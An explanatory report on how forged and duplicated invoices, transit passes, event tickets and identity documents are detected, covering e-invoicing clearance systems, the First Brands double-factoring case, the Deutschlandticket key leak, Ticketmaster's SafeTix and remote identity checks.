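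The supplier may also email a PDF, but only as a courtesy. According to Stripe's *E-invoicing for the flat-rate tax regime in Italy*, an invoice formally counts as issued only if it goes through SdI. If the factory pays only from the files that SdI delivers, a forger gains nothing by making a perfect image of an invoice.

In Poland's system, KSeF, an invoice legally exists only once the finance ministry's platform has validated it, according to the law firm CMS's *Cross‑Border Tax Forecast 2026 in Poland*. The platform gives each invoice a number and a QR code. The code on a printed copy links to a web address that contains the seller's tax number, the date and a hash of the invoice file, so anyone holding the paper can check that the invoice is in the system. Fiscal Requirements, a site about tax rules, notes that suppliers don't need to sign their invoices because KSeF ensures they are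 authentic. A stolen KSeF login is therefore as useful for forging a supplier's invoices as a stolen signing key would be.

India's invoice registration portal returns each registered invoice with a reference number, a digital signature and a QR code (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2020). The reference number is a hash of the seller's tax number, the financial year, the document type and the invoice number. The amount is not part of the hash, so the reference number stays valid if a forger changes 12,400 to 42,400. The signed QR code does contain the total, so a clerk can scan it and compare that figure with the printed one.

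| | Italy (SdI) | Poland (KSeF) | India (registration portal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nearly all businesses, whoever the customer is | Sales to Polish businesses and public bodies, and sales abroad | Sales to businesses, by firms with turnover above 50 million rupees |
| Start | 2019; smallest firms since January 2024 | Largest firms February 2026; most others April 2026; smallest January 2027 | Largest firms October 2020; present threshold since August 2023 |
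| How a buyer checks | Receives the invoice from SdI or opens it on the tax website | Finds it in KSeF or scans the QR code | Scans the signed QR code or looks up the reference number |

Forgers can exploit these limits. KSeF does not cover invoices from foreign suppliers, so a missing KSeF number does not show that an invoice from a German firm is forged. Even for Polish suppliers, a missing number is weak evidence of forgery this year, because penalties begin only on 1 January 2027, according to Fiscal Requirements. None of the three systems covers ordinary restaurant receipts, so employers cannot use the systems to check lunch claims.

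India also limits backdating. Since April 2025, firms with a turnover of at least 100 million rupees have been unable to register an invoice more than 30 days old, according to an official advisory quoted by ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute. A fraudster can no longer get a valid invoice from such a firm for a purchase dated last year.

The European Union adopted a plan for cross-border sales, called VAT in the Digital Age, in March 2025. From 1 July 2030, a company that sells to a business in another member state will have to issue a structured electronic invoice and report the invoice data to its own tax authority. The authorities will share the data to find mismatches. The plan does not require clearance, in which an authority must approve an invoice before it becomes valid. Countries that already have their own systems, such as Italy, have until 2035 to align them.

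### The five frauds after clearance

Clearance works best against altered amounts. If a bookkeeper changes 12,400 to 42,400 on a PDF, the manager who approves the payment can open the tax authority's copy and see the original amount. Clearance also stops invoices from an invented supplier with no tax number, because SdI will reject the file. It doesn't stop invoices from a shell company, which is a real company with a real tax number.

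An outsider can't change the bank account on a filed invoice and needs the supplier's credentials to file a new one, so it is easier to email the factory that the supplier has changed banks. Payment details are optional in the Italian and Polish formats, and India's QR code omits them, so the clerk may have no account number in the official record to compare with the email. Poland partly addresses this with a public list of the bank accounts that businesses have declared. A company that pays a larger invoice into an unlisted account risks losing the tax deduction, so its clerk has a reason to check.

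Clearance does not stop a supplier from selling the same invoice to two lenders. The tax authority records the sale but not who has advanced money against it, so both lenders would find a valid record. Clearance also doesn't help if the valves never left the warehouse, because SdI checks the arithmetic and the tax numbers but cannot check whether the goods were shipped.

### Valid records of sham sales

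An industry of shell companies exploits the last weakness by selling false invoices. Suppose the factory's owner wants to cheat the tax authority, and a shell company offers to sell him an invoice for valves that don't exist. The shell company clears the 12,400-euro invoice through SdI. The factory pays it by bank transfer, to have a payment to show an inspector, and the shell company returns 11,600 euros in cash, keeping 800 euros as its fee. The factory then subtracts 2,236 euros of VAT from what it owes, which leaves it 1,436 euros better off after the fee. It also reports a lower profit. The shell company disappears without paying any VAT.

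Mexico has the clearest official figures on false invoices. It has required all businesses to use electronic invoices since 2014, and an authorised company must check and number each one before it is valid. In June 2019 the tax authority, SAT, said it had identified 8,204 companies that had issued about 8.8 million invoices for simulated transactions, costing the state roughly 354 billion pesos in tax, or more than $18 billion at the time. These invoices would have had genuine official numbers, because the system requires them.

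SAT publishes a list of companies that it believes invoice for sales they could not have made, for example because they have no staff or premises. Once a company's listing is final, its invoices lose their tax effect, and each customer has 30 days to prove that its purchases were real or correct its tax return. An honest customer will look for contracts, delivery notes and photographs, all of which a dishonest customer can generate with AI.

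In India, the false claims concern credits for goods and services tax (GST), the country's form of VAT. The finance ministry told parliament in 2025 that central tax officers had detected 15,283 cases of false credits in the year to March 2025, worth about 588 billion rupees ($7 billion). Over five years, the total was 44,938 cases worth about 1.79 trillion rupees. A national inspection drive in 2023 found 21,791 registered businesses that did not exist. In June that year, police in Noida, near Delhi, said they had broken up a gang suspected of using other people's identity details to register more than 2,600 shell companies.

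The Indian amounts more than doubled between 2022–23 and 2024–25, while registration was extended to smaller and smaller firms. The figures show that a great many false invoices still reach the tax system. The increase doesn't show that registration failed, because officers were also searching harder and the figures include invoices from businesses too small to have to register them.

*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar trade in Ecuador, using records of individual transactions between firms to trace companies that the tax authority had identified as fake. About 5% of firms used invoices from these "ghosts" each year, and the ghost invoices made up 14% of those firms' purchases. Large firms were frequent customers. Many of the false purchases were just below the amount at which the law required payment through a bank, presumably because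 a bank payment leaves evidence. The tax authority recovered substantial tax when it pursued the ghosts' customers, who had assets and an address, instead of the ghosts.

### What electronic invoicing did to reported sales

Economists have found that electronic invoicing makes firms declare more. Peru made it mandatory for different groups of firms at different times, and *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) compares firms that had to adopt it with firms whose turn had not yet come. Declared sales, purchases and value added all rose by more than 5% in the first year, with the effect concentrated among small firms and in sectors where evasion was more common. The design is solid, but most of the increase probably comes from real sales that firms used to hide, so it is poor evidence about invoices for sales that never took place.

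Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, studied a shop-receipt scheme in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Shops had to report receipts to the tax authority. Shoppers who gave their tax number received a small rebate and lottery tickets, and could check online that the shop had reported the sale. Retailers' declared revenue rose by at least 21% over four years compared with that of wholesalers, whom the scheme affected much less. Tax revenue rose by only 9.3% after the cost of the rewards, partly because shops also declared higher expenses.

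Some of those extra expenses were surely real, since a shop that hides sales also has to hide the stock it sold. But another study from Ecuador gives reason to suspect that others were false. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) examined firms that the tax authority had told about gaps between their declared revenue and other records. The firms raised their declared revenue, but for every extra dollar they declared 96 cents of extra costs. The study concerned tax on profits, not VAT, but under either tax a firm has more reason to buy false invoices for its costs when the government can see its sales.

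Governments also need time to use the data. In July 2024, Italy's revenue agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate (2024), set out how it would alert businesses whose 2021 VAT returns differed from their electronic invoices, so that they could correct any errors. These alerts catch suppliers who cleared an invoice but left it out of their return. By then, two and a half years after the end of 2021, a shell company could easily have disappeared, although the agency may act sooner when it suspects organised fraud.

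### First Brands

The United States has no VAT and no clearance, and lenders there must check for themselves whether an invoice is real and whether anyone else has bought it. This can go badly wrong, as it did with First Brands, an American car-parts company that filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with more than $9 billion of liabilities. It had raised money partly by factoring, which means selling unpaid invoices at a discount to finance companies called factors.

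The day after the filing, Charles Moore, whom the company had appointed to oversee its restructuring, declared that its independent directors were examining whether it had factored the same invoices more than once (*First Brands faces investigation into double financing of receivables, inventory*, in the trade-finance magazine GTR). By December, investigators had found that the company sold some invoices to several factors, inflated others and made up others. Chapter11Cases' *First Brands Seeks Court Approval for Reconciliation Procedures*, an AI-written summary of the court filing, puts the invoices sold to factors at about $3.0 billion, of which advisers could not match roughly $2.5 billion to any sale of goods. The company may have used inventory as collateral twice as well. Fortune (2025) quoted Moore as saying that inventory supposedly transferred to separate financing vehicles still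 appeared to be backing the company's other loans.

According to GTR's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*, a court-appointed examiner found in April 2026 that First Brands had supplied its invoice data in spreadsheets that staff prepared by hand and uploaded to a financing platform. Its lenders typically never saw the invoices, so even an accurate forgery detector would have had nothing to examine.

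Company executives told the examiner that factoring worked differently in Europe, where banks often connected to a client's accounting system and extracted the data themselves. They said the European teams of Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after noticing problems with its information. These are the recollections of executives at a company under investigation, but they fit the evidence, because many of the false invoices did not match the company's own system. A borrower who also falsified the accounting system would be harder to catch this way.

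First Brands also collected its customers' payments and passed them on to the factors. The examiner said that with one lender, Leucadia, this allowed the company to repay old invoices with money from selling new ones. If customers had paid the factors directly, an invented invoice would have been discovered when nobody paid it, and two factors that had bought the same invoice would soon have noticed they were waiting for the same payment.

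At least one factor may have had a warning. According to GTR's *Litigation plan against First Brands financing companies “not feasible”, court rules*, Marc Kirschner, an expert witness for First Brands' managers, argued that the factor Katsumi discovered in 2023 that invoice data it had bought did not match the underlying invoices, and kept buying for two more years. Kirschner also said that staff at PrimeRevenue, the platform, had told First Brands in 2024 to check files' document properties before submitting them. He took this as a sign that the staff knew First Brands had written its suppliers' invoices itself. PrimeRevenue says it provides technology and does not verify invoices. The judge did not rule on Kirschner's claims, and creditors who opposed the plan called his evidence "cherry-picked fragments".

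The double selling also hurt customers. Several factors wrote to them demanding direct payment, and many customers stopped paying anyone for fear of having to pay twice. Chapter11Cases reports that they withheld about $150 million on invoices that showed no sign of having been factored.

In January 2026 federal prosecutors charged First Brands' founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with bank and wire fraud, among other offences. They allege that the brothers directed staff to submit fake, inflated and double-pledged invoices (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*). Both have pleaded not guilty. Another executive, Peter Brumbergs, has admitted inflating invoices and pledging collateral twice (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea*, 2026). The former finance chief,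 Stephen Graham, has also pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. The brothers' trial should begin in February 2027 (Trucks, Parts, Service, *Former First Brands execs released from home confinement*, 2026).

On 24 August 2026, the bankruptcy court rejected First Brands' plan to repay creditors through lawsuits and ordered the company into liquidation. Nobody has fully established which factor owns which invoice. The examiner had a budget of $7 million, asked for more and did not get it, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026).

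### How a financing registry finds a duplicate

American lenders file public notices of their claims on a borrower's assets, but one notice can cover all of a company's invoices in a single phrase. To catch an invoice that a supplier has sold twice, lenders need a register of individual invoices that they can consult without revealing their customers to competitors.

Hashes make this possible. When the valve supplier offers invoice 0418 to a first bank, the bank's software writes out the main facts, such as both companies' tax numbers, the invoice number, the date and the amount, in a fixed order. It hashes the text and sends the hash to the registry. A second bank that receives the same invoice a week later computes the same hash, and the registry warns it that someone has already financed the invoice.

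But if one bank enters "INV-0418" and the other "0418", the hashes differ and the registry finds no match. Banks have to agree on a strict format, and they can also send several hashes, each covering a different set of invoice details. A hash that leaves out the amount would still match if the supplier raised it from 12,400 to 42,400 for the second bank.

A supplier could defeat most of these combinations by changing the invoice number to 0419 and changing the date. Clearance would help if both banks required the tax authority's number. The supplier would then have to clear invoice 0419 as well and owe VAT on it, and the factory would receive a bill for valves it never ordered.

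Hashes can also reveal an invoice's contents, because the details are easy to guess. If someone knows everything except the amount, there are only ten million possible amounts below 100,000 euros, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. A registry therefore has to keep the hashes confidential.

The Association of Banks in Singapore launched a registry of this kind in June 2023, after a series of frauds in commodity trading. Banks submit hashed document data and get an answer in near real time, according to GTR's *Singapore goes live with anti-fraud registry to eliminate duplicate financing*. MonetaGo, the company that built the registry, runs it in a confidential computing environment, meaning hardware designed to hide data even from the operator, according to GTR's *MonetaGo picked to deliver Singapore’s Trade Finance Registry*.

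The registry's records come only from participating banks, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *ABS Counters Trade Finance Fraud with Newly Launched Trade Finance Registry*. If the first lender is a fund that never joined, or a bank in a country without a registry, the second lender's search finds nothing. MonetaGo wants to narrow this gap by matching hashes across borders. First Brands' factors included investment funds and other non-bank lenders, so a registry limited to banks would have missed many of its sales. Even a registry with every lender in it would have caught only the invoices that First Brands sold more than once, because an invented invoice with a new number has no duplicate to find.

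Lenders face the same problem with bills of lading, the receipts that shipping companies issue for cargo. Whoever holds the original bill can claim the goods, so banks lend against it, and a borrower can use a forged or duplicate bill to get a second loan. Since February 2025, banks in Singapore have been able to check in real time whether a bill is genuine, and around 70% of the registry's banks planned to use the service, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Trade Finance Registry and SGTraDex further strengthen trade finance risk mitigation* (2025).

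Electronic bills of lading offer stronger protection. A British law of 2023 gives them the same legal force as paper if the system holding them lets only one party control each bill at a time. A lender who takes control of a bill therefore knows that no other lender has it. Invoices lack this protection because a supplier can sell the debt without handing anything over.

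## What stops forged and copied tickets?

Copying is the main problem with tickets because it costs nothing. A seller can send one concert ticket to two fans, just as a supplier can sell one invoice to two lenders. A signed barcode makes it very hard to invent a ticket or change its date, but a screenshot contains the same data and signature as the original, so it passes inspection unless the checker has information besides the code.

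### Four defences

Suppose a fan buys a ticket with a static signed barcode and sells a screenshot of it to ten strangers. The venue's scanners check signatures offline, so each one can reject only the codes it has already scanned itself. If the ten strangers use ten different doors, they all get in.

Connected scanners stop a copied ticket from being used twice by looking up each ticket in a central list and marking it as used. If someone sells copies of one ticket to ten strangers, the first to arrive gets in and the other nine are turned away, so the system protects the venue but not those nine buyers. The list helps less on trains, where inspectors may scan the same monthly pass many times. A second scan is therefore not suspicious unless it comes minutes after one at the other end of the country.

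Checking tickets against a list of blocked ones catches only those that somebody has already reported, while a list of issued tickets also catches a forgery with a perfect signature, because the issuer has no record of selling it.

Another defence is a code that changes every few seconds. In a simple version, the phone and the scanner share a secret number and combine it with the time. Say the secret is 73, and both devices count the 15-second periods since midnight. At 19:30 the count is 4,680. Multiplying it by 73 gives 341,640, and the phone shows the last three digits, 640. Fifteen seconds later it shows 713, and a screenshot of the first code no longer works. Subtracting 640 from 713 reveals the secret, so real systems use a hash function instead of multiplication. Even then, someone who extracts the secret from the phone can produce every future code.

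The issuer can also tie the ticket to a person or a device. If the ticket carries a name, the inspector compares the name with an identity card, which takes time. To tie the ticket to a phone, the issuer can include the phone's public key in the signed ticket. The phone then signs the current time with its private key, and the inspector's device can check both signatures offline.

| Defence | Ticket with invented details | Copy of a real ticket | Connection |
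|---|---|---|---|
| Static signed barcode | Fails, unless the forger has a signing key | Passes | Not needed |
| List of issued tickets | Fails, even with a stolen key | Only the first gets through a gate; several may pass on trains | Needed, or a recent download |
| List of blocked tickets | With a stolen key, passes until somebody reports it | Passes until somebody reports it | Needed, or a recent download |
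| Changing code | Fails, unless the forger has the secret | A screenshot fails within seconds | Depends on the design |
| Name or device | Fails only if the signature does | Fails if the inspector checks the identity card or the phone | Not needed |

### One German pass, two barcode systems

The Deutschlandticket is a monthly pass for local and regional public transport throughout Germany. Sales grew from 6.4 million in May 2023, its first month, to 14.5 million in December 2025, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Informationen zur Nutzung des Deutschlandtickets* (2026). The pass is not transferable and carries the passenger's name and date of birth (Stadtwerke Jena, *Tarifbestimmungen Vertragsbestimmungen Deutschlandticket*, 2026).

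No single organisation runs the pass. Nils Zeino-Mahmalat, who heads VDV eTicket Service, told a trade fair in March 2025 that it had more than 130 "product owners" among Germany's regional associations and operators, Railway Gazette reports. VDV eTicket Service coordinates one of the two barcode standards that the pass uses.

The federal and state governments agreed on the pass in November 2022, and the industry had half a year to implement it. Railways used the barcode of the International Union of Railways (UIC), while many city and regional networks used a German standard called VDV-KA. Both stayed in use because replacing either would have taken too long.

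In the VDV system, a central body manages the signing keys, companies sign with special security modules, and a tamper-proof record lists every ticket. The railway system had much looser controls. *Ergebnisdokument Deutschlandticket UIC* (Postir, Sprengel and colleagues, 2023) sets out its rules. Each company generated its own keys, kept the private key and sent the public key to Deutschlandtarifverbund (DTVG), the railways' fare association. DTVG published the public keys as a trust list for inspectors to download, but it did not control how companies stored their private keys.

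The same document described connecting everyone to the railways' European ticket database as unrealistic, because many of the companies were small and rural inspectors often had no signal. It listed a procedure for handling the misuse of keys as a later improvement. By the end of 2023, the testing company TÜV Rheinland had found considerable gaps in the railway system's key management and blocking lists, according to heise online's *Rail Industry Risks Deutschlandticket*.

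### A shop with a bus company's key

An online shop called D-Ticket then spent months selling passes with valid signatures from Vetter, a bus company in Lutherstadt Wittenberg. Customers who bought partway through a month paid only for the rest of it, a discount that official sellers did not offer. They left good reviews because the passes worked. Heise online's *Beware of invalid Germany tickets* found that the company named on the site had registered only at the end of 2024, at a London address that rents out virtual offices.

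Small mistakes exposed the passes. Some were labelled "Senior", a fare that does not exist, and an inspector noticed a spelling error, according to Zeino-Mahmalat. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, then searched its inspection logs and found about 50,000 of the passes. heise online's *39C3*, a report on a December 2025 talk by the security researchers Q Misell and Maya Boeckh, puts the damage at 2.9 million euros or more, based on 50,000 passes at the monthly price of 58 euros. Deutsche Bahn does not check every pass, so the shop probably sold more, though some of its customers would never have paid full price.

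DTVG knew about the misuse in December 2024 but did not block the key until early February 2025. According to internal minutes obtained by heise online, the delay was due to the "vacation and illness of the responsible employee", who had no stand-in. Other transport companies heard about the case only at the end of January, and the shop kept selling until then.

The railway system also had no national list for cancelling individual passes, so DTVG could only reject everything signed with the key, including passes that Vetter had sold to honest customers. European health authorities had the same problem with forged COVID certificates. Vetter told heise online that none of its customers lost out, because it had been using a new key since January. That is possible, since the specification calls for a fresh barcode each month, so a company that changed keys in January could have replaced its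 customers' codes by February. D-Ticket's customers were certainly affected, and many learned that their passes were invalid when an inspector charged them a 60-euro penalty.

Nobody has established how the key got out. Misell and Boeckh consider theft, carelessness such as leaving the key on a public server, and a weakness in the ageing signature scheme, DSA-1024 with the SHA-1 hash. Prosecutors are investigating, according to a ministry's answer in the Baden-Württemberg state parliament. DTVG found that its contracts gave it no enforceable way to act against Vetter. The bus company had said it now changed its keys regularly, but the researchers reported in December 2025 that its passes still carried the same key as in March.

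A list of issued passes would have exposed the shop's passes at the first scan, because Vetter had no record of selling them. The specification's objection about rural signal does not rule out a list, because an inspector's device could download it overnight. At 16 bytes per hash, a list of 15 million passes is 240 megabytes. Passes sold during the day would be missing until the next download, so an inspector would need to accept those on the signature alone.

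### Genuine passes bought with other people's money

The larger losses came from genuine passes obtained through payment fraud. A customer ordered a pass through a Telegram channel for 5 to 30 euros. The fraudster then bought it from a transport company in the customer's name and paid by direct debit from a stranger's bank account. Misell and Boeckh explain in *All my Deutschlandtickets gone* that setting up a direct debit online often requires little more than an account number and a ticked box. Most companies issued the pass immediately, before the bank had processed the payment. By the time the account holder noticed and reversed the debit, the customer had often finished travelling.

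A pass bought with a fraudulent payment has a valid signature, the right name and an entry in the issuer's records, and it can be on the customer's own phone. Of the defences in the table, only a list of blocked tickets can stop it, and only after the company learns of the fraud and cancels the pass.

Misell and colleagues retrieved almost 1,200 passes from a badly secured illegal shop. According to heise online's *Illegal ticket stores*, 797 of them came from Rhein-Main-Verkehrsverbund (RMV), the transport association for the Frankfurt area. Those that heise online examined used the better-protected VDV standard, but this didn't prevent the fraud because it took place at the checkout. In response, RMV temporarily disabled direct debit and credit card payments for new customers in its app.

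All types of fraud together caused losses of up to 267 million euros from January to October 2024, according to heise online. The monthly sales in the federal government's answer add up to about 130 million passes over those ten months, worth 6.4 billion euros at that year's price of 49 euros. The losses would then be at most about 4% of sales.

That estimate is uncertain. In 2023 the transport companies recorded a monthly gap of 60,000 to 1,000,000 passes between reported sales and the number of users found by market research. heise online interpreted this as a clear sign of massive fraud. Baden-Württemberg's transport ministry later said that sales over the previous eighteen months were within the survey's margin of error. But passes bought with stolen bank details may count as sales, in which case the comparison would miss them. The federal government said in March 2026 that it had no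 information on how many invalid passes inspectors find.

The transport companies also had less reason to act quickly than a shop losing its own money, because federal and state budgets compensated them for losses. Decision-makers had forecasts of annual damage above 100 million euros from early 2024.

### What the industry has fixed

In April 2025 the industry associations announced binding standards against Deutschland-Ticket fraud, with deadlines of 30 June and 1 October, but withheld the details to avoid helping fraudsters (VDV, *Gegen Betrug beim Deutschland-Ticket*, 2025). The measures that later became known include bank account checks, a central blocking list, keys stored in secure data centres, and copy-protected phone tickets from 2026.

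In July 2025, Deutschlandtarifverbund (DTVG) opened a portal that offers a central barcode service, records every pass issued under the railway standard and lets inspectors query a blocking list online, according to its *Neues Portal stärkt die Sicherheit elektronischer Tickets* (2025). From October, inspectors were supposed to refuse passes from any company that had joined neither this portal nor the VDV system.

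Companies had only partly met that goal by the end of the year. Deutsche Bahn made 98% of all queries to the blocking list, while several hundred other companies shared the remaining 2% or made none. Deutsche Bahn also inspects a great many passengers, so the figure does not prove that the others were idle. The Munich startup mo.pla, which sells Vetter's passes, refused to join and set up its own system for cancelling tickets, so companies must also connect to that system to check mo.pla's passes properly.

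Since 1 May 2026, a pass has been valid only if its seller is on a public list. Customers can check a shop against the list before paying, and D-Ticket would have failed that check. Inspectors can't use the list directly, according to Koordinierungsrat Deutschlandticket's *Positivliste; Änderung der Tarifbestimmungen* (2026). When the council made the decision in February, the industry still had to work out how removing a seller from the list would lead to blocking its passes on inspectors' devices.

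Copy protection is also behind schedule. VDV eTicket Service has developed Motics, which links a pass to one phone and shows a constantly changing barcode. A copy stands out, even offline, because its code does not update, according to a product description for the UITP Summit, a public transport conference. An industry working group, Arbeitsgruppe Kontrolle (2024), expected changing barcodes to matter from January 2025 at the earliest. According to *Accelerating Ticket Inspection and Enabling Smarter Products with Motics* (Zeino-Mahmalat, 2026), half of the nearly 15 million passes still have no copy protection, so inspectors must compare them with an identity card.

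His company's field trials suggest why inspectors might skip that step. An inspection took 12 seconds with Motics and 20 with an identity check, which for a bus with 50 passengers comes to 10 minutes against almost 17. The presentation gives the difference as 62%, but going from 20 seconds to 12 saves 40%. Even the smaller saving is a good reason for a transport company to adopt Motics, whether or not it worries about fraud.

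Railways are also adopting changing barcodes. *EUTicket when* (Boeckh, 2026) describes their introduction for the digital BahnCard 100, a season ticket for almost the whole German rail network.

Phone tickets also depend on the companies that run the apps. Since 26 November 2026, a security incident at the provider INIT Cloud Solutions has prevented passengers of many transport companies from buying tickets or opening ones they have paid for. Hesse (2026), in *Deutschlandticket*, reports that the provider has not said whether it was an attack or when the apps will return. Passes on chip cards still work. The transport company in Ulm told its inspectors to be lenient and accept payment or order confirmations where appropriate, but some passengers elsewhere say that inspectors refused theirs. An inspector who accepts an order confirmation must again judge a document by its appearance, and image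 generators can forge one.

### Ticketmaster's changing barcode

Ticketmaster, the American ticket seller owned by the concert promoter Live Nation, introduced SafeTix in about 2019. The ticket's barcode refreshes every 15 seconds. As a side effect, a holder can transfer the ticket only within Ticketmaster's own platform.

Ticketmaster presented this as a defence against fraud. A fan can no longer sell the same screenshot to ten people. A transfer inside the platform also moves the ticket from one account to another, so the buyer does not have to trust the seller to delete their copy.

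404 Media's *Scalpers Work With Hackers to Liberate Ticketmaster's ‘Non-Transferable’ Tickets* reports that two researchers worked out how Ticketmaster generates its barcodes, which made it possible to produce them without the app. After one of them published the findings in February 2024, ticket brokers tried to hire the researcher. Some brokers already had a similar method. They bought tickets legally, regenerated the codes on their own servers and delivered them to customers, even for tickets Ticketmaster had declared non-transferable.

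AXS, a smaller rival with similar barcodes, sued over the practice and called the recreated tickets "counterfeit". The vast majority scanned as genuine because they were real tickets that brokers had moved outside the app. The research did not give anyone a way to invent a ticket for a seat they had not bought. It did bring back an older risk for people buying from brokers, since a dishonest broker could send the same working code to two customers and only the first to scan it would get in.

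The US Justice Department claims that SafeTix also served to control resale. Its antitrust complaint, as reported in 404 Media's *Ticketmaster Used Revolving Barcodes to Control Ticket Resale Market and Surveil Customers*, says that Ticketmaster's share of the resale market rose rapidly at about the time SafeTix arrived. Fans found it harder to use competitors such as StubHub and SeatGeek, and Ticketmaster collects fees from both buyer and seller on tickets resold on its own site. Ticketmaster predicted in internal documents that SafeTix would enlarge its customer database by up to 30 to 40%, because the company would learn who came with the buyer.

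The timing alone does not prove the motive, but preventing fraud justifies only part of the design. Conduition, the pseudonymous researcher who reverse-engineered SafeTix, told 404 Media that Ticketmaster could document its codes and let other resale sites verify a ticket and replace its secret when it is sold. A screenshot would still expire after 15 seconds, and the seller's copy would still stop working. The best objection is that each extra site would give thieves another place to break in, roughly as happened with the German signing keys. That risk is a reason to choose the sites carefully, but it does not require Ticketmaster to be the only one.

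One week into a trial in New York in March 2026, the Justice Department agreed to a settlement that lets Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. The terms include a $280 million fund for the states' claims and a right for outside promoters to distribute up to half of their tickets through rival platforms (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). The department argues that the settlement helps artists and venues sooner than anything the states could win (Law360, *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*). As of 24 November, the judge had not decided whether to approve the deal.

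Thirty-three states and Washington, D.C. continued the case without the department and won a unanimous verdict on 15 April. The jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised the first sale of tickets at major concert venues and that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket. The findings Houghton describes concern first sales and large amphitheatres, so they leave open the question about SafeTix and resale.

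If the verdict survives Live Nation's challenges, a trial on remedies could start in February 2027. The states want Ticketmaster separated from Live Nation or, at least, broader sales of venues and rules that open Ticketmaster's systems to other software. Such rules could lead to something like Conduition's proposal, but Live Nation plans to appeal, which could delay any order into 2028.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and seven states are separately suing Ticketmaster in Los Angeles. They allege that it let brokers use automated software and multiple accounts to get around its purchase limits, and collected $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024. A court refused to dismiss the case in September 2026, and the two sides have proposed trial dates in 2028. If the FTC is right, Ticketmaster restricted fans transferring single tickets much more strictly than brokers buying hundreds.

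### Where generative AI makes a difference

AI is of little use to a forger once somebody scans the code. An image generator can draw a convincing ticket, but it can't compute the issuer's signature, and a forger needs only a screenshot to copy a real code. The German fraudsters relied on a stolen key and stolen account numbers, which a better picture could not have replaced.

A fan who buys from a stranger online is in a much weaker position, because she has no scanner and sees only an image. A scammer can use AI to generate a ticket for whichever seat she wants, a matching order confirmation and a photograph of the ticket in somebody's hand, and a chatbot can politely answer her questions for as long as it takes. This costs the scammer little money, but so did the old method of sending one real screenshot to every victim, and it is not obvious how many more people the new method deceives.

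Public statistics on ticket fraud do not seem to separate AI fakes from real tickets sold twice, and such data would be hard to collect. Fans usually learn of the fraud when the gate rejects their code, and the rejection looks much the same whether the ticket is an AI fake or a real one that someone else has already used.

A buyer can check more than the appearance of a Deutschlandticket. Free apps read the barcode and show which company's key signed it, and the public list shows whether the seller is authorised. If a ticket has a changing code, a practical check is for the buyer to have the seller transfer it in the official app before she pays, although the seller then has to trust her to pay. Paying through the official resale site protects both of them, but Ticketmaster charges fees there.

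## How can an identity document be checked at a distance?

A bank that opens accounts online sees only a picture of the customer's identity document. A border guard can tilt a passport to make the hologram move, feel the raised printing and put the page under ultraviolet light. None of these checks works on a photograph, yet banks, hotels and websites often ask for one. Some also ask for a selfie to compare with the photo on the card, but a forger can put their own photo on the fake card.

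A photograph is also easy to reuse. If a hotel keeps a copy of a guest's identity card, a dishonest employee or a hacker can send the same picture to a bank.

### OnlyFake

The website OnlyFake sold fake identity documents that exploited this weakness. Its operator, a Ukrainian named Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Customers generated about 10,000 fakes or more between 2021 and 2024. They could order driving licences from any American state and passports from the United States or about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000, and choose whether each fake looked like a scan or a photograph taken on a table. Prosecutors say the fakes let people get past the identity checks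 that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use to prevent money laundering.

The fakes cost roughly $15 each, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents. At that price, the prosecutors' minimum count of 10,000 fakes would have brought in $150,000, but Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds. The site therefore probably sold many more, unless customers often paid well over $15.

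Das and colleagues describe the fakes as AI-generated, while the prosecutors mention only a website with a menu. The difference matters less now that ordinary image generators can make similar fakes. The survey describes a public demonstration in Bengaluru in 2025 in which a generative model produced realistic copies of two Indian identity cards. It also cites reports that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky used AI to forge South Korean military ID cards.

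### Fooling the camera or bypassing it

A forger can get a fake card into a remote check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the forger shows a genuine camera a false object, such as a printed licence or a picture of one on a tablet. In an injection attack, the forger skips the camera and feeds a false image into the data stream. If a website accepts uploaded files, injection takes no skill. If it requires a live camera, the forger can install a program that poses as a webcam and plays a prepared video.

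Defences against photographed screens often fail against injected images, which are fed to the software instead of the camera's picture. Photographing a screen tends to produce moiré, a wavy pattern that appears when the screen's grid overlaps with the camera's, and software can look for it. An injected image wasn't photographed from a screen, so it has no moiré. The checker needs evidence about the route the image took, for example that it came from an unmodified app on a real phone. Detectors that judge the picture itself are a weak fallback because they miss many of the newest fakes.

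NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set out requirements for three levels of confidence in a person's identity. American federal agencies use the guidelines for their online services, and some companies follow them. At the middle level, an organisation that checks applicants remotely without a live conversation must test for presentation attacks and analyse the images for signs of AI generation, according to iProov (2025). iProov says very few products can detect when someone has replaced the whole video stream, and it sells one that it says can. NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* advises buyers to ask for independent tests of such products under the conditions attackers would create.

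At the highest level, the applicant has to go to a site or device that the provider controls, so using their own phone at home isn't enough, however good the software is.

### Reading the passport chip

Most countries now put a chip in their passports, and many phones can read it with the radio they use for contactless payments. The phone must first compute a key from details printed inside the passport, so a stranger can't read the chip through a bag.

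The chip holds the printed details, a digital copy of the photograph, and a signed list with a hash of each. The bank's software hashes the data it receives, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature with the issuing country's public key. A forger who swaps the photograph changes its hash and can't sign a new list.

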